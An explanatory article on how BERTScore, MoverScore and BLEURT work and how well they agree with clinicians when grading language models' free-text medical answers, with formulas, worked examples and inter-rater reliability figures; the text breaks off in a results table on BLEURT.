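# BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore as measures of answer quality in medical question answering

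## Scoring free-text medical answers against a reference

BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT are automatic metrics for machine-written text. Each compares a text with a reference that is treated as correct, usually written by a person, and gives a higher score the closer the two appear in meaning. The metrics came out of research on tasks such as machine translation and image captioning. Medical researchers now use them to grade the answers that large language models give to patients and clinicians.

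Automatic metrics are appealing mostly for a practical reason, which is that they score an answer in a fraction of a second, while a doctor needs several minutes. Older metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE and BLEU, remain more common than BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*, reviewed 113 studies of medical text generation from 2018 to 2024. ROUGE appeared in 74 of them, BLEU in 60, BERTScore in 20 and BLEURT in six. MoverScore is absent from their table. Only 36 studies collected human ratings on a numerical scale.

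### Candidate and reference answers

Many tests of medical AI use multiple-choice exam questions, which a computer can mark by comparing a letter with the answer key. But when Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer choices, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. Patients don't give a chatbot a list of options, so the second figure is closer to the accuracy they would get.

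Marking is hard without multiple-choice options because a correct free-text answer can take many forms. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore dropped string matching and had another language model mark the answers.

In one case from *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), a relative asks whether an 88-year-old woman needed the antibiotics she received in hospital after hitting her head. A clinician, working from the hospital notes, replies that a chest X-ray pointed to pneumonia, that she improved on intravenous antibiotics, and that the drugs were therefore necessary. The clinician's reply is the reference answer, and an AI system's reply to the same question is a candidate answer. A much shorter candidate that explained in one line that she had a lung infection would also be right.

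A reference is one good answer among several, and some datasets supply more than one. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of open-ended medical questions, has three reference answers for each of 93 test questions about wounds.

A reference can also be wrong. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), an emergency physician checked 241 reference answers to questions about hospital records and found 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. These figures come from one dataset and one physician, who had also designed the system under test, so they can't be generalized to other references. Any metric that compares a candidate answer with a faulty reference will give the candidate a higher score for repeating the error.

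### Why counting shared words underrates a paraphrase

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. BLEU, the standard metric in machine translation for many years, computes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It usually does this for runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score of very short candidates. ROUGE mostly computes how much of the reference appears in the candidate. The ROUGE-L variant uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

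Suppose a woman asks whether isotretinoin, an acne drug, could affect a baby if she became pregnant, and the reference answer is "Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects." One candidate answer is "This drug may seriously harm an unborn baby." It is correct, but it scores zero on both BLEU and ROUGE because it shares no words with the reference. A second candidate is "Isotretinoin can cause severe dry skin." It does not answer her question, but it shares four of its six words with the reference, three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is about 0.51, and its ROUGE-L recall is two thirds.

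Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) made the same complaint in *BERTScore* with an everyday example. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". METEOR, an older metric meant to fix this problem, also matches word stems and dictionary synonyms, but it still gets this example wrong.

### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

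The similarity metrics do not require the answer and the reference to use identical words. They start from a language model such as BERT, which first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words stay whole, while a rare drug name may be split into several pieces.

The model then assigns each token a contextual embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that depend on the surrounding words. For example, "cold" gets different numbers in "she caught a cold" and in "her hands are cold". BERT learns these numbers by predicting hidden words from the rest of the sentence, across a vast amount of text. Words that fit many of the same gaps, such as "drug" and "medicine", tend to end up with similar numbers.

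To compare two embeddings, the metrics need a measure of closeness, and BERTScore uses cosine similarity. One can picture each list of numbers as an arrow. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For arrows *a* and *b* the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

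A measure that compares embeddings can give "harm" partial credit for matching "defects", so the correct warning about isotretinoin no longer scores zero. BERTScore and MoverScore combine many such token comparisons into one score. But an embedding captures how people use a word, and a false sentence can use words in the same way as a true one.

### What clinicians rate

Researchers usually test a metric by checking whether it agrees with expert ratings, so it matters what the experts rated. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found six qualities assessed across 71 studies: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Forty-five studies assessed factual correctness, the main part of accuracy. Only 12 assessed whether an answer could cause harm, and only one assessed whether it gave suitable warnings.

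An accurate medical answer can still be harmful. An answer about acne treatment that recommends isotretinoin without mentioning the risk in pregnancy may endanger a reader, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, therefore list harm separately from accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness.

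Scales also vary. A five-point scale is the most common, but Yim and colleagues had doctors give 0, 0.5 or 1, and Soni and Demner-Fushman used "yes", "partially" and "no" for whether a reply answers the question. The choice matters most for answers that are half right. Under the completeness scale in *HealMed* (2026), a partly correct answer that lacks useful information earns 3 out of 5. Under the instructions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), an answer that covers only part of the solution counts as incorrect, as does a dangerous one.

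Grading instructions agree more about wording. The German instructions accept medically correct synonyms, and *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, instructed doctors not to penalise an answer for differing from the reference in style or vocabulary. N-gram metrics count matching words, so they penalise differences in wording that these clinicians accept.

### Measures of agreement

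Five statistics recur in comparisons between metrics and clinicians, or between one clinician and another.

- Pearson's r, from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is blind to scale: a metric that gave every answer half the clinician's mark would still reach 1. High correlation therefore does not make two measurements interchangeable, as *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* points out.
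- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order of the answers counts.
- Kendall's τ compares answers two at a time. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree, in the worked example from *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*.
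- Kappa (κ) applies to raters who sort answers into categories. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's version covers two raters; Fleiss's and Randolph's cover more.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is, roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, with the rest coming from the raters and from noise. By a common convention, which *Reliability of the test of gross motor development* follows, values below 0.50 are poor.

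A metric's agreement with human ratings can be measured at two levels. Answer-level agreement is how well the metric's scores for single answers follow human ratings of the same answers. System-level agreement is how well the metric ranks whole systems by their average scores over many answers.

| Answer | Clinician's rating (1–5) | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| System A, question 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
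| System A, question 2 | 3 | 0.90 |
| System B, question 1 | 4 | 0.60 |
| System B, question 2 | 2 | 0.70 |
| System A, average | 4 | 0.85 |
| System B, average | 3 | 0.65 |

The four answers form six pairs. The metric orders three pairs as the clinician does and reverses the other three, so τ is 0, as are r and ρ. The metric therefore doesn't help rank individual answers in this example. But the metric and the clinician both give System A the higher average score, so they agree perfectly at the system level.

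Comparing two systems proves little, since chance alone would pick the better one half the time. Serious comparisons need many more systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked 28 systems on 100 patient cases and also found closer agreement for systems than for single answers. Averaging helps because a metric's errors on single answers partly cancel, but it does not correct an error that consistently favours one system, such as scoring long answers too highly when one system writes at length. A hospital choosing between two products can use a metric that works only on averages, but such a metric is not adequate for stopping a single bad reply before a patient reads it.

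### How far clinicians agree with one another

All of these comparisons treat the human rating as the standard, but human raters do not always agree. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured their agreement on 100 real patient questions from a health app, each paired with three answers, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the 300 question-answer pairs, three to each pair, under two designs. In the coarse design they judged the answer as a whole. In the fine-grained design they judged single sentences, up to six per answer, with the rest of the answer in view. The table gives agreement as Randolph's κ, with two values in the fine-grained column because the study scored the sentence ratings in two ways.

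| Quality | Coarse | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues argue that a factual error appears in one sentence, where a rater can find it, whereas relevance depends on the whole answer. Judging risks is harder still, because the rater has to notice what is missing. When the physicians re-rated six pairs at the end of the study, their whole-answer ratings for risks matched their earlier ones only 47% of the time, though six pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

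The design also changed which answers scored best for correctness. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians scored 0.78, behind GPT-4 at 0.92 and Llama at 0.93. When raters judged individual sentences, the physicians led with 0.99, followed by GPT-4 at 0.98 and Llama at 0.93. The order reversed completely, although the whole-answer gap between the two models was too small to be meaningful. A metric that matched one of these human rankings would therefore not match the other. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for substance, since the physicians wrote the shortest answers.

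Expert time is the other constraint. Experts took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 to complete a full set of sentence ratings. At 239 seconds each, three ratings for each of the 2,800 answers in Soni and Demner-Fushman's study would take about 560 hours. Rating only three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences.

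The correctness figures need some care, because Randolph's κ overstates agreement beyond chance when nearly all answers deserve the same mark. It assumes that chance agreement is spread evenly over the categories, while Fleiss's κ estimates chance from how often raters used each one. Soni and Demner-Fushman had medical students rate whether a reply used the evidence in the patient's notes. Pairs of raters agreed 76.5% of the time, but 82.6% of all labels were "yes". Fleiss's κ is 0.22, while Randolph's formula gives about 0.65 for the same agreement rate. Bologna and colleagues' answers were mostly correct, so their 0.90 is probably due in part to the same effect.

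The ICC, by contrast, can understate agreement when answers differ little in quality. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of advice for women after childbirth, three clinical experts had poor ICCs for correctness and safety because most answers to the guideline-based questions scored high. A κ of 0.90 in one study and a poor ICC in another may therefore reflect similar levels of agreement between raters.

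In *BanTMedQA*, two general practitioners rated answers on a five-level scale, giving the same mark to 62.5% of them and marks within one level of each other to 93.8%. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an AI reply met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones. This pattern is partly true by definition, since a reply that half the raters pass is one they disagree on, but a weaker pattern remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for this. A metric's correlation with one doctor's ratings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely a second doctor's ratings would match the first's.

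## How BERTScore and MoverScore compute a score

BERTScore and MoverScore both start by computing a contextual embedding for each token in the reference and candidate answers. BERTScore then pairs each token with the token in the other text whose embedding is most similar, while MoverScore matches the two texts as a whole, minimizing the total distance between their embeddings. BLEURT learns to predict human ratings instead of pairing tokens.

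### BERTScore step by step

First, a language model, called the encoder, processes the reference and the candidate separately and produces an embedding for each token. Zhang and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, so calculating cosine similarity requires no division.

The second step is to compute the cosine between every reference token and every candidate token. A reference of *m* tokens and a candidate of *n* tokens give a table of *m* × *n* cosines.

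BERTScore then matches each token to the token in the other text with which it has the highest cosine similarity. This matching is greedy, meaning that each token is matched independently of the rest. Several tokens can therefore be matched to the same token, and some tokens may never be chosen as a match.

The last step is to average the best cosines. If *r*ᵢ stands for the reference tokens and *c*ⱼ for the candidate tokens, then

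Recall = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*r*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

Precision = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*r*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Recall falls when the candidate omits something in the reference, such as a warning about side effects. Precision falls when the candidate adds something that is not in the reference, whether the addition is true or false. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one.

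Suppose the reference is "take with food" and the candidate is "take after meals". The table below shows invented cosine similarities, with reference tokens in the rows and candidate tokens in the columns.

| | take | after | meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **take** | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| **with** | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| **food** | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.93, so recall is 2.79 / 3 = 0.93. The three columns have the same highest values as the rows, so precision and F1 are also 0.93. The similarity between the two uses of "take" is below 1 because their surrounding words differ.

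Recall and precision usually differ, especially when one text is longer. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues compare the reference "the weather is cold today" with the candidate "it is freezing today". The highest cosine similarities for the five reference words are 0.713, 0.515, 0.858, 0.796 and 0.913. "Weather" has the lowest value because the candidate has no word for it. The average of the five, 0.759, is the recall. All four candidate words have fairly good matches, so precision is higher, at 0.820, and F1 is 0.79.

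A short candidate has fewer tokens that could go unmatched, so a system can gain precision by writing less. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five language models' answers to 11,528 questions from Reddit, using Reddit users' replies as references. The models' average answer length ranged from 12 to 33 words, although all were told to stay under 50. BERTScore precision differed between models by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but the largest gap fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for answer length.

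When a question has several reference answers, Zhang and colleagues score the candidate against each one and keep the highest score, so the candidate needs to resemble only one of them to score well.

### Weighting rare words

The plain average counts "with" as heavily as "food". BERTScore has an optional correction, inverse document frequency (idf), which gives more weight to tokens that appear in few of the reference texts. For a token *w* and a test set of *M* references,

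idf(*w*) = −log (number of references that contain *w* / *M*)

To compute weighted recall, BERTScore multiplies each reference token's highest cosine similarity by that token's idf, sums the products and divides by the sum of the idf weights. Precision works the same way with the candidate's tokens.

In a test set of 100 references, "take" appears in 50, "with" in 80 and "food" in 5, so their weights are 0.69, 0.22 and 3.00. A second candidate, "take with water", has best cosines of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.85 for these words. Without weights, its recall is 0.94, slightly above the 0.93 of the correct candidate, "take after meals". With weights, its recall drops to 0.88, while that of the correct candidate rises to 0.94. Weighting corrects the ranking here because the important word is rare. A common word such as "not" gets little weight even when it is important.

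Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting sometimes helped a little in machine translation and sometimes not at all, so they left it out of most of their experiments. It helped more with image captions. According to the notes for their software package, the weights become unreliable when there are few references. This is a concern in medicine, where test sets are often small. Yim and colleagues' set, for example, has only 93 wound questions.

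### Why raw scores crowd together, and how rescaling spreads them

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores usually fall within a small part of that range. With RoBERTa-large, the default encoder for English, scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note that accompanies the software. A score of 0.87 may therefore look high but belong to one of the worst answers in the set.

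The embeddings are part of the cause. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured the average cosine between the embeddings of randomly chosen words in BERT and two other language models, ELMo and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, but it was higher in almost every layer because the embeddings lie within a narrow cone. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last, where even unrelated words had embeddings that pointed in nearly the same direction.

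Greedy matching raises the scores further, because BERTScore keeps only the highest cosine similarity for each token. A full stop or a "the" will usually have a near-perfect match even in an unrelated sentence.

Baseline rescaling makes the numbers easier to read. Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and averaged the BERTScores of the pairs. The average is the baseline *b*, the score to expect from two texts that have nothing to do with each other. The rescaled score is

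(F − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

After rescaling, an unrelated pair scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. With an illustrative baseline of 0.83, the F1 of 0.93 for "take after meals" becomes (0.93 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83), or about 0.59. This baseline is realistic, since an example from the software package rescales a raw F1 of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of 0.83.

Rescaling subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers, Pearson's r or Kendall's τ. With a baseline of 0.83, a gap of 0.01 between two systems grows to about 0.06, but the random variation in the scores grows by the same factor, so the larger gap is no stronger evidence of a difference between the systems.

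The ranking is reliable only among scores from the same encoder, layer and language, because each combination has its own baseline. Zhang and colleagues scored one type of translation system on two tasks, using a different encoder for each task.

| Task | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.63 |
| German to English | 0.944 | 0.668 | 0.83 |

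The German-to-English output appears closer to its references on raw scores but further from them on rescaled scores. Raw BERTScores from two medical papers that use different encoders are no easier to compare.

A rescaled score of zero is also a low baseline. It comes from random web sentences, which differ in topic, style and length, whereas a wrong answer to a medical question shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with the reference. Krishnappa and colleagues built a stricter baseline by pairing each set of Reddit replies with a model's answer to a different question. The models' answers to the matching questions had raw F1 scores of 85.3% to 86.6%, only one to three points above this baseline. Rescaling widened the gap to between 6 and 13 points. A medical study could build the same baseline with almost no extra work by shuffling its answers among the questions.

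A published BERTScore may not have been rescaled, because rescaling is off by default in Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, a widely available implementation.

### The choice of encoder and layer

An encoder processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces its own embedding for every token. BERTScore uses the embeddings from a single layer. For each encoder, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from WMT16, the 2016 round of an annual machine translation competition. Layers at or somewhat above the middle tended to do best, and agreement with the ratings dropped sharply at the last layer.

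BERTScore takes its embeddings from a layer chosen using human ratings of translated news, and another layer might suit clinical text better. Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying model as not optimised for any particular evaluation task, which is true of the embeddings but not of the choice of layer.

The table gives the recommended layer for each of six encoders, and the average Pearson correlation between each encoder's F1 and human ratings of single sentences in WMT17. The averages cover translations into English from seven languages.

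| Encoder | Layer used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet-base | 5 of 12 | 0.66 |
| XLNet-large | 7 of 24 | 0.68 |
| BERT-base | 9 of 12 | 0.71 |
| BERT-large | 18 of 24 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 17 of 24 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-large, tuned on entailment data | 19 of 24 | 0.76 |

The correlation varies by 0.10 across the rows even though the formula is the same, so "BERTScore" refers to a family of metrics. The software package now supports about 130 encoders, including some for scientific and medical text, and its notes recommend DeBERTa-xlarge, a newer encoder, over the default.

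Published studies use different settings. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of how well language models can put their own internal states into words, used layer 40 of DeBERTa-xlarge with rescaling and without idf. Krishnappa and colleagues used layer 12 of RoBERTa-large instead of the recommended layer 17. Both papers state their settings, so readers can see that the scores are not comparable. The package makes settings easy to report by printing a short code with the encoder, layer, idf setting and software version, which Zhang and colleagues ask users to publish with their results.

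### Length limits

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on passages of at most 512 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the text. Zhang and colleagues warn that BERTScore is undefined for longer texts and that their software cuts off everything after the 510th token.

The limit was harmless for translated sentences, but it can matter for medical answers. In ordinary English, 510 tokens is a little under 400 words, and fewer when the text contains long drug names that split into many tokens. Chatbots often write more than that, and they tend to put advice on when to seek emergency care at the end. If the software drops the last paragraph, the score is the same whether the advice there is right, wrong or missing.

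Zhang and colleagues suggest XLNet for long texts, but the two XLNet models have the lowest correlations in the table above. Later versions of the package add encoders designed for long documents, such as Longformer and BigBird. A researcher could also split long answers into parts and score each one, but would then have to decide which part of the reference to compare with which part of the candidate.

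Speed is not much of a constraint. Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 pairs of sentences per second on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring the 2,800 answers in Soni and Demner-Fushman's study would take about 15 seconds. The actual time would be somewhat longer because answers are longer than sentences.

### MoverScore as a transport problem

MoverScore adapts an idea from logistics called the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least work needed to fill a set of holes from piles of earth with the same total volume. Work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Word Mover's Distance applies this idea to text, with candidate tokens as the piles, reference tokens as the holes, and distance measured between their embeddings.

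Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, define the cost as follows. Let *a*ᵢ be the weight of candidate token *i*, *b*ⱼ the weight of reference token *j*, and *C*ᵢⱼ the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their embeddings. A transport plan *F* sets how much weight *F*ᵢⱼ moves from *i* to *j*. The metric finds the plan that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ

on the condition that each candidate token sends out exactly its weight, Σⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ, and each reference token receives exactly its weight, Σᵢ *F*ᵢⱼ = *b*ⱼ. The weights come from idf and add up to 1 in each text.

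For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 cos). The three matches in "take after meals" then have distances of 0.20, 0.49 and 0.37. If all the tokens have equal weight, the plan with the smallest weighted total distance moves "take" to "take", "after" to "with" and "meals" to "food", for a total of 0.35. A perfect match would have a total of 0.

Zhao and colleagues also compute a version of MoverScore for pairs of neighbouring words, in which the embedding of a pair is the idf-weighted sum of its two word embeddings. In their translation tests, it did no better on average than the single-word version.

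The embeddings themselves differ from BERTScore's in two ways. MoverScore combines BERT's last five layers, so there is no single layer to choose. It does so with power means, a family of averages with the formula

*h*(*p*) = ((*z*₁ᵖ + … + *z*₅ᵖ) / 5)^(1/*p*)

where *z*₁ to *z*₅ are the values at one position of the embedding in the five layers. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, +∞ the maximum and −∞ the minimum. MoverScore computes all three at every position and joins the results into one list, three times as long as a single embedding.

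Zhao and colleagues also trained BERT further on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This training changes BERT's embeddings and produces an entailment model. MoverScore uses only the changed embeddings, not the model's prediction of whether two sentences contradict each other.

MoverScore discards part of the text before it computes a score. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that it keeps only the first piece of any word that the tokeniser splits, and that Zhao and colleagues removed common words such as "the" when they scored summaries but not when they scored translations. These steps make it more likely that two users of MoverScore will get scores that cannot be compared. Dropping word pieces is especially worrying in medicine because drug names are the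 words most likely to be split. However, the first piece's embedding depends on the pieces after it, so it retains some of their information.

The direction of a MoverScore needs checking because papers define the score differently. Zhao and colleagues describe a score that is highest when two texts have the same meaning. *BioPars* (2025), which uses the metric for Persian biomedical text, gives a formula in which MoverScore is the transport cost, so a lower value would be better.

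### Where the two ways of matching differ

BERTScore's greedy matching can match any number of tokens to the same counterpart. MoverScore gives each token a fixed weight, and once a reference token's weight is used up, nothing more can be matched to it. The two metrics can therefore score a candidate differently when it repeats itself.

Suppose the reference is "fever, cough" and the candidate is "fever, cough, cough, cough". To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the commas, give all words in a text equal weight and use the same embedding for a word wherever it appears. The cosine similarity between "fever" and "cough" is 0.60.

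Under BERTScore, every word has an exact counterpart in the other text, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1 despite the repetition. Under MoverScore, the three occurrences of "cough" hold three quarters of the candidate's weight, but "cough" in the reference can receive only half. The remaining quarter has to move to "fever", at a distance of 0.89, which gives a total weighted distance of 0.22. With a real encoder, BERTScore would fall slightly below 1 because each repeated "cough" has different neighbours.

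A realistic version would be an answer that mentions both symptoms but keeps returning to the cough. MoverScore gives this answer a lower score because its emphasis differs from the reference's. Whether that penalty is appropriate depends on the question, since a clinician may not mind an answer that dwells on one symptom as long as it names both.

Zhao and colleagues call MoverScore's approach soft alignment because one token's weight can spread over several tokens in the other text. They show that BERTScore's precision and recall are also a kind of transport cost, but computed with a transport plan that has not been optimised.

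Both metrics can also give a high score to two sentences whose numbers differ greatly. *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, compared "revenue increased by 4%" with "revenue increased by 40%". BERTScore's greedy matching pairs "4" with "40", and the score stays high because their embeddings are similar. *FinNuE* attributes this to greedy matching and the way tokenisers split numbers. But MoverScore's optimal transport plan would also pair "4" with "40", since every other word has an exact counterpart. The problem therefore lies mainly in the embeddings, and both metrics would have the same problem with a dose of 4 mg in place of 40 mg.

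### The original validation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 351 translation systems from the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2018 and 12 systems that wrote captions for photographs.

BERTScore's system-level agreement with human ratings in translation was generally very high. For the 16 German-to-English systems of 2018, its F1 had a correlation of 0.999, but BLEU already reached 0.971, which left little room for improvement. For the five Turkish-to-English systems, F1 had a correlation of only 0.499, compared with 0.657 for BLEU. With so few systems, misjudging one can produce such a result.

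The gains were clearer for single sentences, which correspond to single answers in question answering. Kendall's τ rose from 0.415 with BLEU to 0.550 with BERTScore for German-to-English translation, and from 0.178 to 0.264 for Chinese to English. At 0.264, BERTScore still puts 37% of pairs in the wrong order.

For image captions, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people want a caption to cover the main objects in a picture and care less about what else it contains. They recommend F1 for translation, but the caption result shows that the best measure depends on what the raters value. To match medical raters who object to false additions as much as to omissions, a score would need to include both precision and recall.

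Zhao and colleagues tested MoverScore on the WMT17 translations, where each translation had at least 15 human ratings. The table gives the average correlation with those ratings over seven language pairs.

| Metric | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Word Mover's Distance with older, context-free embeddings | 0.471 |
| METEOR++ (a later version of METEOR) | 0.610 |
| RUSE (trained on human ratings) | 0.685 |
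| BERTScore F1 | 0.719 |
| MoverScore without entailment training | 0.725 |
| MoverScore | 0.743 |

MoverScore scores 0.024 higher than BERTScore, and entailment training accounts for 0.018 of that difference. The first row shows that transport achieves little with weak embeddings.

Both teams also compared the two ways of matching on equal terms. When Zhao and colleagues gave both metrics embeddings from the same layer of BERT, the two performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues added MoverScore's other improvements to BERTScore one by one. Greedy matching averaged 0.717 and transport 0.698 without any of these improvements, and 0.739 and 0.737 with all of them. Solving the transport problem therefore contributes almost nothing to MoverScore's agreement with human ratings. BERTScore with RoBERTa-large reaches 0.76 on the same translations, which is better than MoverScore with the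 smaller BERT-base.

None of these tests involved medical text; the translations were of news articles. Zhao and colleagues also tested MoverScore on news summaries and photo captions, where it did as well as BERTScore or slightly better, and on computer-generated replies in dialogues about hotels and other services. On the replies, no metric correlated even moderately with human ratings; the highest correlation was 0.298. Zhao and colleagues suspect that encoders represent names and numbers poorly, and both are common in medical answers.

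Translation also differs from question answering because a reference translation determines nearly everything a good candidate has to express, while a good answer can differ in content from the reference answer. The correct one-line reply about the lung infection would have low recall because much of the clinician's longer reply has no close match in it.

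## How BLEURT is trained and what its scores mean

BLEURT is a regression model that takes a reference and a candidate and predicts the rating a person would give the candidate. It has no rule for matching tokens. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) developed it at Google and trained it on ratings from people who judged translations of news articles. When a medical researcher runs BLEURT on a chatbot's answer, the score therefore estimates how such people would have rated the answer as a translation of the reference.

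### Reading the two texts together

BERTScore encodes the reference and the candidate separately. BLEURT joins them into one input, so the embedding of each candidate token depends on the reference as well as on the token's neighbours. With the right training examples, BLEURT could learn that a "not" in only one of the texts matters a great deal, which BERTScore cannot learn because its formula is fixed.

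The joined input begins with a marker that stands for no word. Its embedding after the last layer, *v*, summarises the pair, and BLEURT turns it into a predicted rating ŷ with a linear formula:

ŷ = *W* · *v* + *b*

*W* is a list of weights, one for each number in *v*, and *b* is a constant. In the larger version of BERT, *v* has 1,024 numbers. If *v* had only two numbers, (0.5, −1.2), with weights (0.8, 0.1) and a constant of 0.3, the predicted rating would be 0.40 − 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.58.

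Training adjusts *W*, *b* and all of BERT's own parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the human ratings *y* and the predictions:

Loss = (1/*N*) Σₙ (*y*ₙ − ŷₙ)²

A pair with a human rating of 0.90 and a prediction of 0.58 contributes 0.32², or about 0.10, to the loss. The loss has no term for meaning or factual accuracy, so BLEURT can lower it by using any feature of the text that helps predict the ratings, including features unrelated to accuracy.

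### Three stages of training

Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 rated translations for their first test, which is very few for a model of BERT's size, so they trained BLEURT in three stages and used the human ratings only in the last.

The first stage is BERT's ordinary training, in which the model predicts hidden words.

For the second stage, Sellam and colleagues automatically altered 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia text to produce about 6.5 million sentence pairs. One method, mask-filling, hides up to 15 tokens and uses BERT to fill the gaps, which gives a fluent sentence that may mean something else. Another, back-translation, translates a sentence into another language and back into English, which usually gives a paraphrase and sometimes a realistic translation error. Finally, they deleted random words from about 30% of the altered sentences to prepare BLEURT for systems that produce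 truncated or empty text.

No person rated these pairs. Existing metrics and models supplied the labels, and BLEURT learned to predict all of them at once.

| Training signal | What it measures | Numbers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 1 |
| ROUGE | Shared word sequences, as precision, recall and F-score | 3 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of embeddings, as precision, recall and F1 | 3 |
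| Back-translation likelihood | How probable each sentence is as a round-trip translation of the other, through French and through German | 4 |
| Entailment | Probabilities that the original implies the altered sentence, contradicts it or does neither | 3 |
| Back-translation flag | Whether the altered sentence came from back-translation or mask-filling | 1 |

The loss for this stage is a weighted sum over the signals *k*, averaged over the *M* synthetic pairs:

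Loss = (1/*M*) Σₘ Σₖ γₖ ℓₖ

The loss ℓₖ is a squared error for the first four signals in the table and cross-entropy for the last two, which penalizes giving the correct category a low probability. Sellam and colleagues chose the weights γₖ by trying different combinations and keeping the one that best predicted human ratings on held-out translations.

When Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on one signal at a time, BERTScore, entailment and back-translation likelihood each improved its agreement with human ratings, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it. They kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway because the two might help on a future task.

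The signals can also conflict. Suppose mask-filling turns "Aspirin lowers the risk of stroke" into "Aspirin raises the risk of stroke". The sentences share five of their six words, so BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore would label them as similar, and the contradiction would show up mainly in the entailment signal. NegBLEURT, a later variant, adds training on negated sentences to address this kind of error.

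In the third stage, Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human ratings from the WMT translation competitions. In their blog post *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, Sellam and Parikh (2020) put the whole collection at about 260,000 ratings and note that it covers only news.

### Agreement with ratings of translations

The table shows results on WMT17, the competition with the most reliable ratings. The figures are Kendall's τ for single sentences, multiplied by 100 and averaged over translations into English from seven languages.

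| Metric | Average τ × 100 |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.4 |
| BERTScore with BERT-large | 53.3 |
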